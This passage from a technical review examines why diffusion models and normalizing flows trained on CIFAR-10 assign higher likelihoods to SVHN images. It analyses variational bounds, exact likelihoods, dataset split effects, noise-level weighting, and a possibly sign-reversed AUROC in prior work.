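Setting v = w gives back m²/2w², the fixed-variance formula. The best choice is v² = w² + E[m²], where E[m²] is the expected value of m², and the average contribution to the bound is then ½ ln(1 + E[m²]/w²). The network sets v² on a logarithmic scale between two limits. The lower limit, w², would be right if the data were a single point, and the upper limit would be right if the data were pure Gaussian noise. A learned variance mostly helps images with large errors when compared with a variance fixed at the lower limit,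 and images with small errors when compared with one fixed at the upper limit, so we can't tell in advance whether it favours CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The two limits differ noticeably only in the first few steps, where the noise is lowest, but those steps also contribute most to the bound.

Nichol and Dhariwal released two versions of the CIFAR-10 network. They trained one mainly on the plain squared error of the noise estimate, adding the bound with a weight of 0.001 and using it to adjust only the variances. This version reaches 3.17 bits per dimension. They trained the other on the bound itself, sampling noise levels with large losses more often to steady the gradients. It reaches 2.94 bits per dimension, but its images score noticeably worse on the usual quality measure. Heng and colleagues do not say which version they used. The choice affects any claim about how well the inverted model fits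 its data, because the two versions differ by 0.23 bits per dimension, or about 700 bits per image.

The number of noise levels is also uncertain. Heng and colleagues computed the bound with the released code's default routine and list 1,000 network evaluations, although both networks were trained with 4,000 levels. They may have used every fourth level, an option the code offers for sampling. Fewer levels loosen the bound. When Nichol and Dhariwal raised the number from 1,000 to 4,000 and retrained with everything else unchanged, the average bound improved from 3.73 to 3.37 bits per dimension. A loss of that size would not change the AUROC if it were equal for all images, and nobody has checked whether it is. However, 1,000 evaluations are enough to compute every level of a 1,000-level bound once, which avoids the large sampling error from scoring an image at a few random levels.

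### Twelve pairs of image sets

Heng and colleagues used the bound as a baseline on twelve pairs of image sets. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but from 100 other classes, and Textures contains close-up photographs of surfaces and patterns.

| Trained on | Outliers: CIFAR-10 | Outliers: SVHN | Outliers: CelebA | Outliers: CIFAR-100 | Outliers: Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
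| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.609 |
| SVHN | 0.990 | – | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| CelebA | 0.814 | 0.105 | – | 0.786 | 0.809 |

The outlier set gets a higher likelihood bound than the training set only in the two pairs where SVHN is the outlier. A model trained on SVHN gives almost all images from the other sets a lower likelihood bound than SVHN images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same one-way pattern in Glow. The CelebA model also ranks the other three outlier sets below CelebA overall, though it misranks many individual images.

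In the rest of the CIFAR-10 row, the bound does hardly better than guessing. That is understandable for CIFAR-100, whose images show different subjects but look much like those in CIFAR-10. CelebA's faces look quite different from CIFAR-10's frogs and trucks, yet the bound is lower for the face in only 57% of pairs. The bound of a CIFAR-10 model therefore ranks SVHN backwards and barely separates the other three sets from CIFAR-10.

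Comparing the models in the table separates the effect of training from the effect of the images themselves. A CelebA image has a higher bound than a CIFAR-10 image in 43% of pairs under the CIFAR-10 model and 81% under the CelebA model. An SVHN image has a higher bound than a CIFAR-10 image in 91% of pairs under the CIFAR-10 model and 99% under the SVHN model.

Suppose again that the bounds follow bell curves of equal width, that SVHN images have an advantage of h standard deviations over CIFAR-10 images under either model, and that training on either set gives its images a further advantage of b. The two AUROCs then give h − b = 1.89 and h + b = 3.29, so h is about 2.6 and b about 0.7. The same calculation for CelebA against CIFAR-10 gives h = 0.5 and b = 0.76. These estimates are crude, since real histograms are not perfect bell curves and their widths vary between models, but they suggest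 that training on CIFAR-10 helps CIFAR-10 images about as much against SVHN as against CelebA. Against SVHN, this is too little to offset h, which is more than three times b.

In their appendix, Heng and colleagues report training their SVHN model with the CIFAR-10 settings, but they do not identify the network used for the CelebA row. It is probably the 32×32 CelebA model they trained for their own method, DiffPath. DiffPath measures how quickly and how sharply an image's path to noise changes, rather than the image's likelihood, and scores 0.910 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with the CelebA network.

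Resizing can also distort comparisons with CelebA and Textures, whose original images are larger than 32×32. Heng and colleagues warn that enlarging only one of two sets blurs its images, and the blur then reveals which set an image came from. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN models work at 32×32, so the larger images only had to be shrunk, which does not add this kind of blur.

### Looking for a second measurement

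*Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists an AUROC of 0.180 for the "input likelihood" of a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This is not an independent confirmation, because the paper takes its likelihood figures from *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). Liu, Zhou and colleagues computed them with the code of Song and colleagues, which integrates the probability-flow equation, so the 0.180 is almost certainly based on exact likelihoods and not on a bound.

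| Source | Model and score | Images scored | High score marks | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heng and colleagues | Improved DDPM, variational bound | Training sets for 0.091, otherwise not stated | Familiar images | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.990 |
| Liu and colleagues | Model of Song and colleagues, probability-flow likelihood | Full test sets | Outliers | 0.180 | 0.520 | 0.974 |
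| Choi and colleagues | Copied from Liu and colleagues | Same | Outliers | 0.180 | 0.520 | 0.974 |

High scores indicate familiar images in Heng and colleagues' paper and outliers in the other two, but the AUROCs mean the same thing in every row.

The 0.091 and 0.180 results come from different networks and different images, so the gap between them can't be attributed to using a bound instead of an exact likelihood. Published values vary this much even for a single type of model. Choi and colleagues list 0.24 for Glow and 0.32 for PixelCNN++, both more than twice what Schirrmeister and colleagues measured. For NVAE, a deep variational autoencoder whose likelihood also rests on a bound, Choi and colleagues list 0.42, which is still inverted, but only slightly.

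Choi and colleagues added noise to an image, had a CIFAR-10 denoiser remove it in a single step, and measured the ordinary pixel distance between the result and the original. That distance, squared and suitably weighted, is one term of the variational bound. They meant to use large distances to identify outliers, but SVHN images had smaller distances than CIFAR-10 images. So a different laboratory, using a different network, also found at least part of the inversion.

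Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they hid half of each image in a checkerboard pattern and had a CIFAR-10 diffusion model fill in the gaps. The AUROC for SVHN was 0.155 with mean squared pixel error as the score, and 0.992 with LPIPS, a distance that compares the features a trained vision network extracts from two images. The filled-in house numbers looked noisy and wrong, although their pixel errors were small. An ordinary autoencoder they trained on CIFAR-10, which does not define a probability density, did even worse under squared error, at 0.025. SVHN images are therefore easy to restore to within a small pixel error, even for networks trained on other images, so they score well on a bound built from pixel errors.

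### SVHN's training and test images differ

The "images scored" column matters more for SVHN than for most image sets because SVHN's official training and test sets follow different distributions. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) showed this in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* for the official division into 73,257 training and 26,032 test images. Benchmarks normally divide one pool of images at random, so that both sets follow the same distribution.

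They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which normally measures the quality of generated images. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of features. If two sets of pictures have feature means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Xiao and colleagues drew two separate groups of 10,000 SVHN training images and one group of 10,000 test images, and repeated the draw five times. The FID was 3.3 between the two training groups and 16.7 between training and test images. For CIFAR-10, both FIDs were 5.2. When they pooled all the SVHN images and divided them again at random, the difference disappeared.

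Xiao and colleagues then trained a diffusion model of the kind Kingma and colleagues introduced on the official SVHN training set. The test images needed fewer bits per dimension than the training images, the reverse of what one expects. After the random re-division, the training images needed slightly fewer bits. A digit classifier had about the same loss on both versions. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the test set contains the same kinds of pictures as the training set, but a larger share of easy ones.

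Their models were trained on SVHN, so the experiment does not directly show how a CIFAR-10 model would score the two halves. But easy SVHN images probably have high likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model too, because the Glows that Schirrmeister and colleagues compared ranked images similarly despite their different training sets. In that case, the inversion would look stronger on SVHN test images than on SVHN training images.

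Heng and colleagues scored the training sets, so the easier test images cannot have contributed to their AUROC of 0.091. Held-out images from both sets should give an even lower AUROC, because the SVHN images would be easier and the CIFAR-10 images would lose any benefit from memorisation. Their table of twelve pairs also gives 0.091 without naming the split, so they may have reused the training-set result. Liu and colleagues' 0.180 and Glow's gap both come from test images, so they probably overstate the inversion for SVHN as a whole.

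Xiao and colleagues plot the gap between the two halves as curves over training, and an FID does not convert into bits, so we can only calculate how large an effect would have to be. If the scores again follow normal distributions of equal width, and SVHN test images score half a standard deviation better than training images, then 0.091 on training images would become about 0.05 on test images, and 0.180 on test images would become about 0.29 on training images. The two halves would have to differ by 1.3 standard deviations to raise 0.180 to 0.5.

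When SVHN is the training set, the easy test images raise the AUROC, because SVHN images are now the ones that are supposed to score well. Under the same assumption of half a standard deviation, Liu and colleagues' AUROC of 0.974 would fall to about 0.94 on SVHN images as hard as the training set. The official split therefore exaggerates the contrast between the two directions by making the CIFAR-10 model look worse and the SVHN model look better, but the shift is too small to create or remove that contrast.

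## The exact probability-flow likelihood of CIFAR-10 models on SVHN

Heng and colleagues computed their AUROC of 0.091 from a variational bound on the likelihood. If that bound were much looser for CIFAR-10 images than for SVHN images, SVHN images could have the higher bound even though their likelihood was lower.

### How uneven the bound would have to be

For a given image, let N be its negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, B the upper limit that the variational bound puts on N, and G = B − N the slack, which is never negative. Averaging over each set gives

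N(CIFAR) − N(SVHN) = [B(CIFAR) − B(SVHN)] − [G(CIFAR) − G(SVHN)].

The average order therefore reverses only if the slack on CIFAR-10 exceeds the slack on SVHN by more than the gap between the two datasets' average bounds.

Heng and colleagues' AUROC puts that gap at about 1.9 standard deviations. One Glow model had an average gap of 1.075 bits per dimension, and a different Glow model had an AUROC of 0.088, which corresponds to 1.91 standard deviations. Combining the two gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.56 bits per dimension. If the diffusion model's bounds are spread equally widely, the bound would have to be looser on CIFAR-10 by about 1.06 bits per dimension, or 3,260 bits per image.

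The bounds probably don't have that much slack. The two CIFAR-10 networks of Nichol and Dhariwal have average bounds of 3.17 and 2.94 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 score in a table in *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (Voleti, Oberman and colleagues, 2021) is 2.56. If neither network's true likelihood is better than that, the slack on CIFAR-10 is at most 0.61 and 0.38 bits per dimension, respectively. That is too little even if the bound on SVHN has no slack.

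The margin is smaller if Heng and colleagues evaluated the bound at 1,000 noise levels instead of 4,000. Nichol and Dhariwal found a difference of 0.36 bits per dimension between those two settings, which would raise the larger limit to 0.97. That is still below 1.06, but the gap is too small to rely on a standard deviation taken from Glow.

### Measurements of the likelihood itself

The best direct evidence is the AUROC of 0.180 that Liu and colleagues obtained with Song and colleagues' code and pretrained CIFAR-10 network. Unless Liu and colleagues altered the code's likelihood routine, Google Research's *likelihood.py* (2020), this AUROC means that the SVHN image had the higher exact likelihood in 82% of SVHN and CIFAR-10 pairs.

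They repeated the test with models trained on other datasets. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 gave an AUROC of 0.193 against SVHN, so the inversion does not depend on CIFAR-10's ten classes. For small gray images, models trained on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST gave 0.152 and 0.172 against MNIST digits. Nalisnick and colleagues had found the Fashion-MNIST inversion in Glow. The likelihood separates the datasets well in the opposite direction, where a model trained on MNIST gave 0.948 against KMNIST and 0.997 against Fashion-MNIST.

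Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), a second laboratory, found the same order in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They computed likelihoods for both datasets with a score-based diffusion model of CIFAR-10 pixels, and SVHN had the higher likelihoods. They report this only as a histogram, without averages or an AUROC, which confirms the direction of the inversion but shows little about its size. For their main experiments, which use a diffusion model of image features, they state a Runge–Kutta solver, a tolerance of 0.00001 and the Hutchinson estimator, but they give no settings for the pixel model.

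*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) uses SVHN as an outlier set, but applies a typicality test to a likelihood bound. The test is two-sided, so its results don't show whether SVHN images score higher or lower than CIFAR-10 images.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, computed exact likelihoods with a flow-matching model. Flow matching mixes an image x with noise z along a straight line, x(t) = (1 − t) z + t x, and trains a network to predict x − z from the mixture. Rearranging the mixture gives x − z = (x − x(t))/(1 − t), so the network's best prediction is

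v = (x̂ − x(t)) / (1 − t),

where x̂ is the same average clean image that a diffusion model's denoiser estimates. Its equation is therefore a probability flow with a different noise schedule, running from noise to image. Bomatter and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the SVHN test set as outliers.

Bomatter and colleagues trace part of the trouble to how the likelihood uses the noise vector z at the end of the path. The log density of z is −½‖z‖² plus a constant, so it depends only on the vector's length. An outlier can map to a vector of ordinary length whose entries are visibly correlated, unlike those of pure noise, and the correlation does not change the latent density. Across their pairs of image sets, they detected outliers better by testing the entries for a normal distribution and for correlation than by using the likelihood. A more accurate likelihood would not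 recover this information, because the formula discards it.

### Continuous normalizing flows as a control

A diffusion model is trained to minimise denoising error, and its probability flow is a by-product. The inversion might therefore arise because the flow was never trained to give likelihoods. Researchers can test this with a continuous normalizing flow, which has the same kind of differential equation and the same likelihood formula but is trained to maximise that likelihood directly.

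Voleti and colleagues trained such flows on CIFAR-10. Their one-resolution model follows *FFJORD* and adds two penalties that keep the paths smooth and the solver fast. Their multi-resolution models split each image into a coarse version and the detail missing from it, then model each part with a separate flow. The split replaces every 2×2 patch with its average and three differences. Multiplying these four numbers by a 4×4 matrix recovers the patch. The matrix has ±1 entries, with the three difference columns scaled by c/4. Its determinant has absolute value 16 before scaling and 16 (c/4)³ = 1 after scaling with c = 2^(2/3). The split therefore preserves volume, so the likelihood of the image is the product of the likelihoods of its parts.

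| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Source | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, other outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, probability flow | Liu and colleagues | 0.180 | 0.520 (CIFAR-100) |
| Continuous flow, one resolution | Voleti and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.48 (TinyImageNet) |
| Continuous flow, two resolutions | Voleti and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.46 (TinyImageNet) |
| Continuous flow, three resolutions | Voleti and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.46 (TinyImageNet) |
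| Glow | Voleti and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.66 (TinyImageNet) |

All three continuous flows give SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 at least as consistently as Glow does. The inversion persists when the equation is trained for likelihood, so explaining it does not require a mismatch between the denoising loss and the likelihood. The comparison with diffusion models is rough because the flows are much smaller (the one-resolution network has about 1.4 million parameters) and fit CIFAR-10 less well, at 3.38 bits per dimension for the one-resolution flow and 3.54 to 3.79 for the others.

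Voleti and colleagues also scored constant images, which received the highest likelihoods, and random pixels, which received the lowest. Nalisnick and colleagues found both extremes in Glow. Voleti and colleagues then cut CIFAR-10 test images into square patches and shuffled them. Shuffling 16×16 patches raised the Fréchet Inception Distance to the CIFAR-10 training set from 3 to 33, and shuffling 8×8 patches raised it to 101, but the likelihood barely changed when the patches were large. The exact likelihood of a continuous flow thus depends mostly on the content within each patch, similar to what Schirrmeister and colleagues found for Glow.

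### What "exact" leaves open

An error would have to favour SVHN by about 1.3 standard deviations to lower the AUROC from 0.5 (chance) to 0.180. With Glow's standard deviation of 0.56, that is roughly 0.7 bits per dimension, or 2,200 bits per image. The known sources of error can be compared with this figure, though it is only as accurate as the standard deviation used to calculate it.

A solver error of 2,200 bits seems unlikely at the default error tolerance of 0.00001 in *likelihood.py*. The default solver settings match those of Song and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether they changed them. The code solves all the images in a batch as one system with shared time steps, so an image whose path bends sharply may get a less accurate result than the others. A run on SVHN with tighter tolerances would easily settle the question, but nobody has published one.

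The code's Hutchinson estimator uses one vector e of random signs per image, and we can calculate the noise this causes for Gaussian data. Suppose the data have covariance Σ with eigenvalues λ, and the flow adds noise up to variance σ² without shrinking the image. The matrix of partial derivatives at noise variance n is then ½(Σ + nI)⁻¹, and integrating it from n = 0 to σ² gives a matrix A with eigenvalues ½ ln(1 + σ²/λ). The code reports eᵀAe instead of the exact value, which is the trace of A.

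For random signs the variance of eᵀAe is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of A. If all pixels have similar statistics, so that the diagonal entries are about equal, that sum is d times the variance of A's eigenvalues, where d = 3,072. When σ² is much larger than every λ, an eigenvalue is a constant minus ½ ln λ, and the standard error comes to

√(d/2) × (standard deviation of ln λ) nats.

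If ln λ has a standard deviation of 2, so that variances typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of about seven, the noise is 78 nats, or 0.037 bits per dimension. Adding this to a spread of 0.56 bits per dimension would change an AUROC of 0.180 by less than 0.001. The noise will be different for a trained network, because it is not linear, but the estimator is unbiased for every image. Its noise makes the likelihoods of the two sets overlap more and pulls the AUROC towards 0.5, so it could hide part of an inversion but cannot produce one.

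*likelihood.py* does not dequantize pixel values by adding uniform noise. The program that calls it has to do so, and Liu and colleagues do not mention the step. Leaving it out would probably raise SVHN's likelihood more than CIFAR-10's, because smooth images have more pixels in flat areas. If a model predicts such a pixel with a Gaussian error of 0.2 levels, the density at the correct whole number is about 2, which counts as −1 bit, whereas with uniform noise the average can never fall below zero. But Heng and colleagues' bound also shows the inversion, and it requires no added noise because it assigns probabilities to whole-number pixels.

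**Two densities from one network.** With an imperfect score, the probability flow and the random denoising process define different densities, so the likelihood under the first can even fall below the bound for the second. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* gives the exact cost of an imperfect score for the deterministic model. Let q be the true density of noisy images at each time, p the density that the deterministic equation defines, and s the network's score. Then

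KL(q₀ ‖ p₀) = KL(q_T ‖ p_T) + ½ ∫ g² E_q[(s − ∇log q)ᵀ (∇log p − ∇log q)] dt.

For the random process, the corresponding upper bound has the squared score error ‖s − ∇log q‖² inside the average. For the deterministic model, one of the two factors is the error of the model's own score, ∇log p, which ordinary training does not control. A small error in s can therefore have a large effect on the likelihood.

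The reason is that the likelihood formula uses the slope of the score. Suppose that in one dimension the network's score is wrong by a sin(kx), with a = 0.01 and k = 1,000. The mean squared error is only 0.00005, but the slope is wrong by as much as ak = 10. The slope errors partly cancel along a path, but this isn't guaranteed. In the same paper, a model trained in the ordinary way on a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians got the density badly wrong near one point, while a model also trained to match the slopes reproduced the density closely.

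The effect is visible on CIFAR-10, where that paper reports about 3.45 bits per dimension for deterministic variance-exploding models and about 3.13 for deterministic variance-preserving ones, even though the variance-exploding models generate excellent images. Liu and colleagues do not say which type of network they used, so the fit of the model that produced the 0.180 is uncertain by about 0.3 bits per dimension.

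All these figures are for images like the training data. The score could be wrong by any amount on lightly noised SVHN images without changing the training loss, and the likelihood of SVHN could then be off by 0.7 bits per dimension in either direction. No theorem rules this out, but a variational bound, a probability flow and flows trained directly for likelihood all give SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, and the same error would have to occur in all three to explain that result. Computing the bound and the probability-flow likelihood of one network on the same CIFAR-10 and SVHN images would show how much the two densities differ on outliers.

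## Where in the noise schedule SVHN gains its advantage

A diffusion model's log-likelihood is a sum of contributions from many noise levels, so one can measure SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 at each level. Light noise hides only fine texture, and heavier noise hides progressively more until only the broad layout remains. If most of the advantage comes from light noise levels, SVHN's smooth texture is the likely cause.

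Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, proved an identity that makes this question precise. Divide a noisy image by its noise level, so that z = √γ x + ε, where γ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Now compare two distributions, the noisy versions of one image x and the noisy versions of all images. At γ = 0 both are pure noise, and the KL divergence between them is zero. As γ grows, z reveals x ever more clearly, and for whole-number pixels the divergence approaches −log P(x). In between it grows at a rate of half the squared error that the best possible denoiser makes on x. Integrating that rate gives

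−log P(x) = ½ ∫₀^∞ E‖x − x̂(z, γ)‖² dγ.

The variational bound has almost the same form, but this is an equality, because x̂ here is the optimal denoiser. The log-likelihoods of two images therefore differ by half the area between their error curves. For a continuous density the integral is infinite, so Kong and colleagues subtract the curve of a standard Gaussian:

−log p(x) = (d/2) ln(2πe) − ½ ∫₀^∞ [d/(1 + γ) − E‖x − x̂(z, γ)‖²] dγ.

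No trained network is an optimal denoiser. Putting a network's errors into the formula gives an upper limit on the average negative log-likelihood of the data, but this is guaranteed only for images from the distribution the network was trained on. For SVHN images under a CIFAR-10 model, the area under the curve is an approximation of the likelihood that is more accurate the closer the network is to the optimal denoiser on those images.

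### How the likelihood weights noise levels

Let λ = ln γ be the log signal-to-noise ratio. Since dγ = γ dλ and γ‖x − x̂‖² = ‖ε − ε̂‖², the identity becomes

−log P(x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ.

The likelihood thus gives equal weight to every unit of λ when the error is measured on the noise. Training on the unweighted error of ε̂, as Ho and colleagues did, draws t uniformly, so a noise level counts more if λ changes slowly with t near it. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) derives the resulting weights for the common training losses. In the cosine schedule of Nichol and Dhariwal, α = cos(πt/2) and σ = sin(πt/2) for t between 0 and 1, so λ = −2 ln tan(πt/2). The time spent per unit of λ is then proportional to sin(πt), which equals 1/cosh(λ/2).

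| Noise standard deviation, in pixel levels | λ | Weight in the likelihood | Weight in the plain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 6.3 | 6 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2.3 | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

The plain loss gives almost no weight to noise of a few pixel levels. In a model with 1,000 steps and the small offset that Nichol and Dhariwal add to the schedule, the first 79 steps raise the noise to about 17 pixel levels and cover 6.1 units of λ, while the next 835 steps cover 8 units. So the likelihood weights each early step about eight times as heavily as a later one.

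Two experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much the likelihood depends on the low-noise region. Kong and colleagues trained the published networks of Ho and colleagues and of Nichol and Dhariwal further, weighting the noise levels as the likelihood does. Their continuous likelihoods on test images improved by 0.28 and 0.19 bits per dimension, because errors at low noise became smaller. Kingma and colleagues had already added high-frequency sines and cosines of the pixel values to their network's inputs. These amplify tiny differences between pixels and improved the likelihood considerably.

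### Why smooth images gain there

The Gaussian case shows where a smooth image gets its advantage. Along a principal axis on which the images have variance v, the best denoiser's expected squared error on the noise is

γv / (1 + γv).

This error is close to 0 while the noise is much larger than the image's own variation, because almost everything along that axis is noise and the network can remove it. It is close to 1 once the noise is much smaller than the variation, because the network can no longer tell the two apart. The switch happens around γ = 1/v, where the noise and the variation are equally strong.

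Suppose a textured image varies by 8 pixel levels along some fine-detail axis and a smooth image by 4. The smooth image's variance is four times smaller, so its error rises ln 4 later on the λ scale, and the area between the two error curves is ln 4. Half of that area, ln 2 nats or one bit, is the smooth image's log-likelihood advantage along this axis. About three quarters of that bit comes from noise between 2 and 15 pixel levels. The broad layout of an image has far larger variance, so its errors rise at much heavier noise.

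A denoiser has to recognise that the image is smooth to gain the whole bit, rather than the 0.54 bits of a single Gaussian. This is easy under light noise, because the surrounding pixels show the smoothness, and hard under heavy noise. The curves of different images must also meet at both extremes. Overwhelming noise is easy to predict in every image, and very faint noise is easy to predict in almost none, at least for a network that has not learned that pixel values are whole numbers. Kong and colleagues found that the standard networks do not learn this by themselves, so a rounding step had to be added.

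### The loss curves of Goodier and Campbell

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, measured how the loss on familiar and unfamiliar images changes with the noise level. They trained models with 1,000 steps and a cosine schedule for 100 epochs, on images resized to 32×32. They then drew 1,000 random images from each test set and scored each one at 100 evenly spaced noise levels, only about eight of which have noise below 17 pixel levels.

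Goodier and Campbell use the absolute error (L1) of the predicted noise instead of the usual squared error, and multiply it by a weight of 0.5 + t/T, where T = 1,000, so the weight triples from the first step to the last. They chose this weight to reduce the influence of image complexity, which they expected to affect the loss at low noise, where added noise is easier to spot in a simple image.

| Trained on | Outliers | Which set has the higher average loss |
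|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-10, at all noise levels |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST at low noise, MNIST at higher noise |

A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 has a higher loss on CIFAR-10 test images than on SVHN images across the whole noise schedule. A model trained on SVHN, the simpler dataset, also has a higher loss on CIFAR-10 images, as an outlier detector needs, and the gap is larger. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST has a lower loss on MNIST digits than on clothing only at low noise. Once the noise is strong enough to hide the details, its loss is lower on clothing.

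The explanation based on fine texture fits the Fashion-MNIST curves well but the CIFAR-10 curves less well, because SVHN keeps an advantage even where noise has wiped out the texture. One possible reason is that house numbers, with a few broad strokes on a plain background, also have simpler layouts than photographs of animals and vehicles. Goodier and Campbell published the curves without a table of values, so we don't know how many bits SVHN gains at each noise level. Someone with a CIFAR-10 network could measure this with little computation, since Kong and colleagues needed only 100 noise levels for a continuous likelihood and could evaluate them in parallel.

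*DUO* (2026) adds a useful control, a second denoiser trained on SVHN itself. The CIFAR-10 denoiser's average squared error on SVHN images splits exactly into two parts when both denoisers are optimal for their own data:

error of the CIFAR-10 denoiser on SVHN = error of the SVHN denoiser on SVHN + E‖x̂_SVHN − x̂_CIFAR‖².

The first part is the error that even the best possible denoiser for SVHN would make. The second is the extra error from using a denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 instead. There is no cross term because the best denoiser's error is uncorrelated with any function of the noisy image.

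In this experiment, SVHN images were easier to denoise with a model trained on SVHN than CIFAR-10 images were with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The extra error from using a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 model on SVHN was only 18% to 51% of that difference, so SVHN kept a lower error under both models. Together, these two estimates matched the measured gap to within 8.3% at all noise levels and 1.3% at the lower ones, so treating the trained networks as nearly optimal seems reasonable.

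Integrating the first part over γ, with the factor ½, gives the entropy of SVHN, which is the average number of bits needed to encode one of its images with an ideal model of SVHN. Integrating the second part the same way gives the KL divergence from SVHN to CIFAR-10, which is the average number of extra bits needed with an ideal model of CIFAR-10 instead. SVHN images get a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10 images under an ideal CIFAR-10 model whenever SVHN's entropy is lower than CIFAR-10's by more than this divergence. Even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 can therefore rank SVHN higher, provided it gives SVHN-like images enough probability to keep the divergence small.

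### An AUROC that contradicts the curves

Goodier and Campbell also used the loss averaged over all noise levels as a detector. They report an AUROC of 0.784 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and a "surprisingly good" 0.941 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But an AUROC of 0.941 means that the SVHN image has the higher loss in 94.1% of CIFAR-10 and SVHN pairs, while their curves show a lower average loss for SVHN at every noise level. If SVHN's average loss is lower at every noise level, its average across noise levels must also be lower, whatever positive weights are used.

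An average and an AUROC can rank two datasets differently, because a few images with huge losses can dominate an average. For that to happen here, the average gap in loss would have to be at least 16 times as large in the 5.9% of pairs where the CIFAR-10 image has the higher loss as in the other pairs. That is unlikely with this kind of loss, since a network that always predicts zero noise has an average absolute error of only 0.8.

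If 0.941 came from a reversed sign, the correct value would be 0.059, which would fit the curves and others' results, such as the AUROC of 0.091 for the variational bound of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model. Bomatter and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 flow-matching model consistently gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 test images, and *Resultant* (2024) reports that a diffusion model's plain likelihood can still fail on the harder pairs of image sets. A reversed sign is therefore a natural guess, but it is unconfirmed. Goodier and Campbell's conference poster repeats that CIFAR-10 has the larger negative log-likelihood whether it is the familiar set or the outlier set, and does not mention 0.941. The paper's conference page carries no correction. Goodier and Campbell built on a public diffusion library, but they do not appear to have released the evaluation code, which would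 show whether the sign was reversed. The paper refers readers to an appendix for its implementation choices, and nobody seems to have published an explanation of the number since.

The sign could have been lost in at least two ways. Outliers should have a high loss but a low value of the corrected score that Goodier and Campbell propose in the same table. A program that treated low values of both as indicating an outlier would reverse every result for the plain loss. The Fashion-MNIST result would then be 0.216 instead of 0.784. That is close to the 0.172 that Liu and colleagues obtained for this pair with exact likelihoods, but it fits poorly with curves on which Fashion-MNIST has the lower loss outside the low-noise region. Alternatively, someone may have swapped the labels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which would leave the 0.784 unchanged and reverse every result reported for SVHN, including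 the corrected score.

The 0.784 can be explained without assuming an error. MNIST has its advantage in the first 79 steps, which receive about 4% of the total weight in Goodier and Campbell's loss. Relative to the later steps, the likelihood gives each of these steps about 15 times as much weight as their loss does. The same model could therefore rank clothing above digits by this loss but below them by likelihood.

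Even with the right sign, then, the loss would tell us little about the likelihood. Goodier and Campbell defend their weights with a theorem of Kingma and Gao. If the weight on the likelihood's integrand never decreases as the noise grows, the weighted loss equals an average of variational bounds for noisy versions of the image, up to a constant. But Goodier and Campbell average uniformly over t, which already brings in the factor sin(πt). Writing t for the fraction t/T, their full weight is

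(0.5 + t) sin(πt),

which climbs from 0 to a peak near t = 0.59 and then falls back to 0. The theorem does not apply to such a weight. If it did, it would give bounds for noisy images, which can rank two sets differently from the bounds for clean ones.

The absolute error is a separate problem because the identity of Kong and colleagues requires squared errors. Training on absolute errors leads the denoiser to predict the median of the plausible values instead of their mean. Absolute and squared errors can also rank images differently. For example, errors of 0 and 2 on two pixel values have a smaller mean absolute error than errors of 1.2 and 1.2 (1.0 against 1.2) but a larger mean squared error (2.0 against 1.44).

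### Subtracting the low-noise loss

Goodier and Campbell's corrected score, the Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio, is

CCLR = L(k) − L(T),

where L(k) is the weighted loss averaged over noise levels up to k, and L(T) is the average over all of them. A familiar image should have a high value. The idea comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), where a second model, trained on randomly perturbed images, captures background statistics. Subtracting its log-likelihood raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931. Goodier and Campbell use the low-noise part of a single model's loss in place of the second model.

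| Training set and outliers | Full loss | k/T = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

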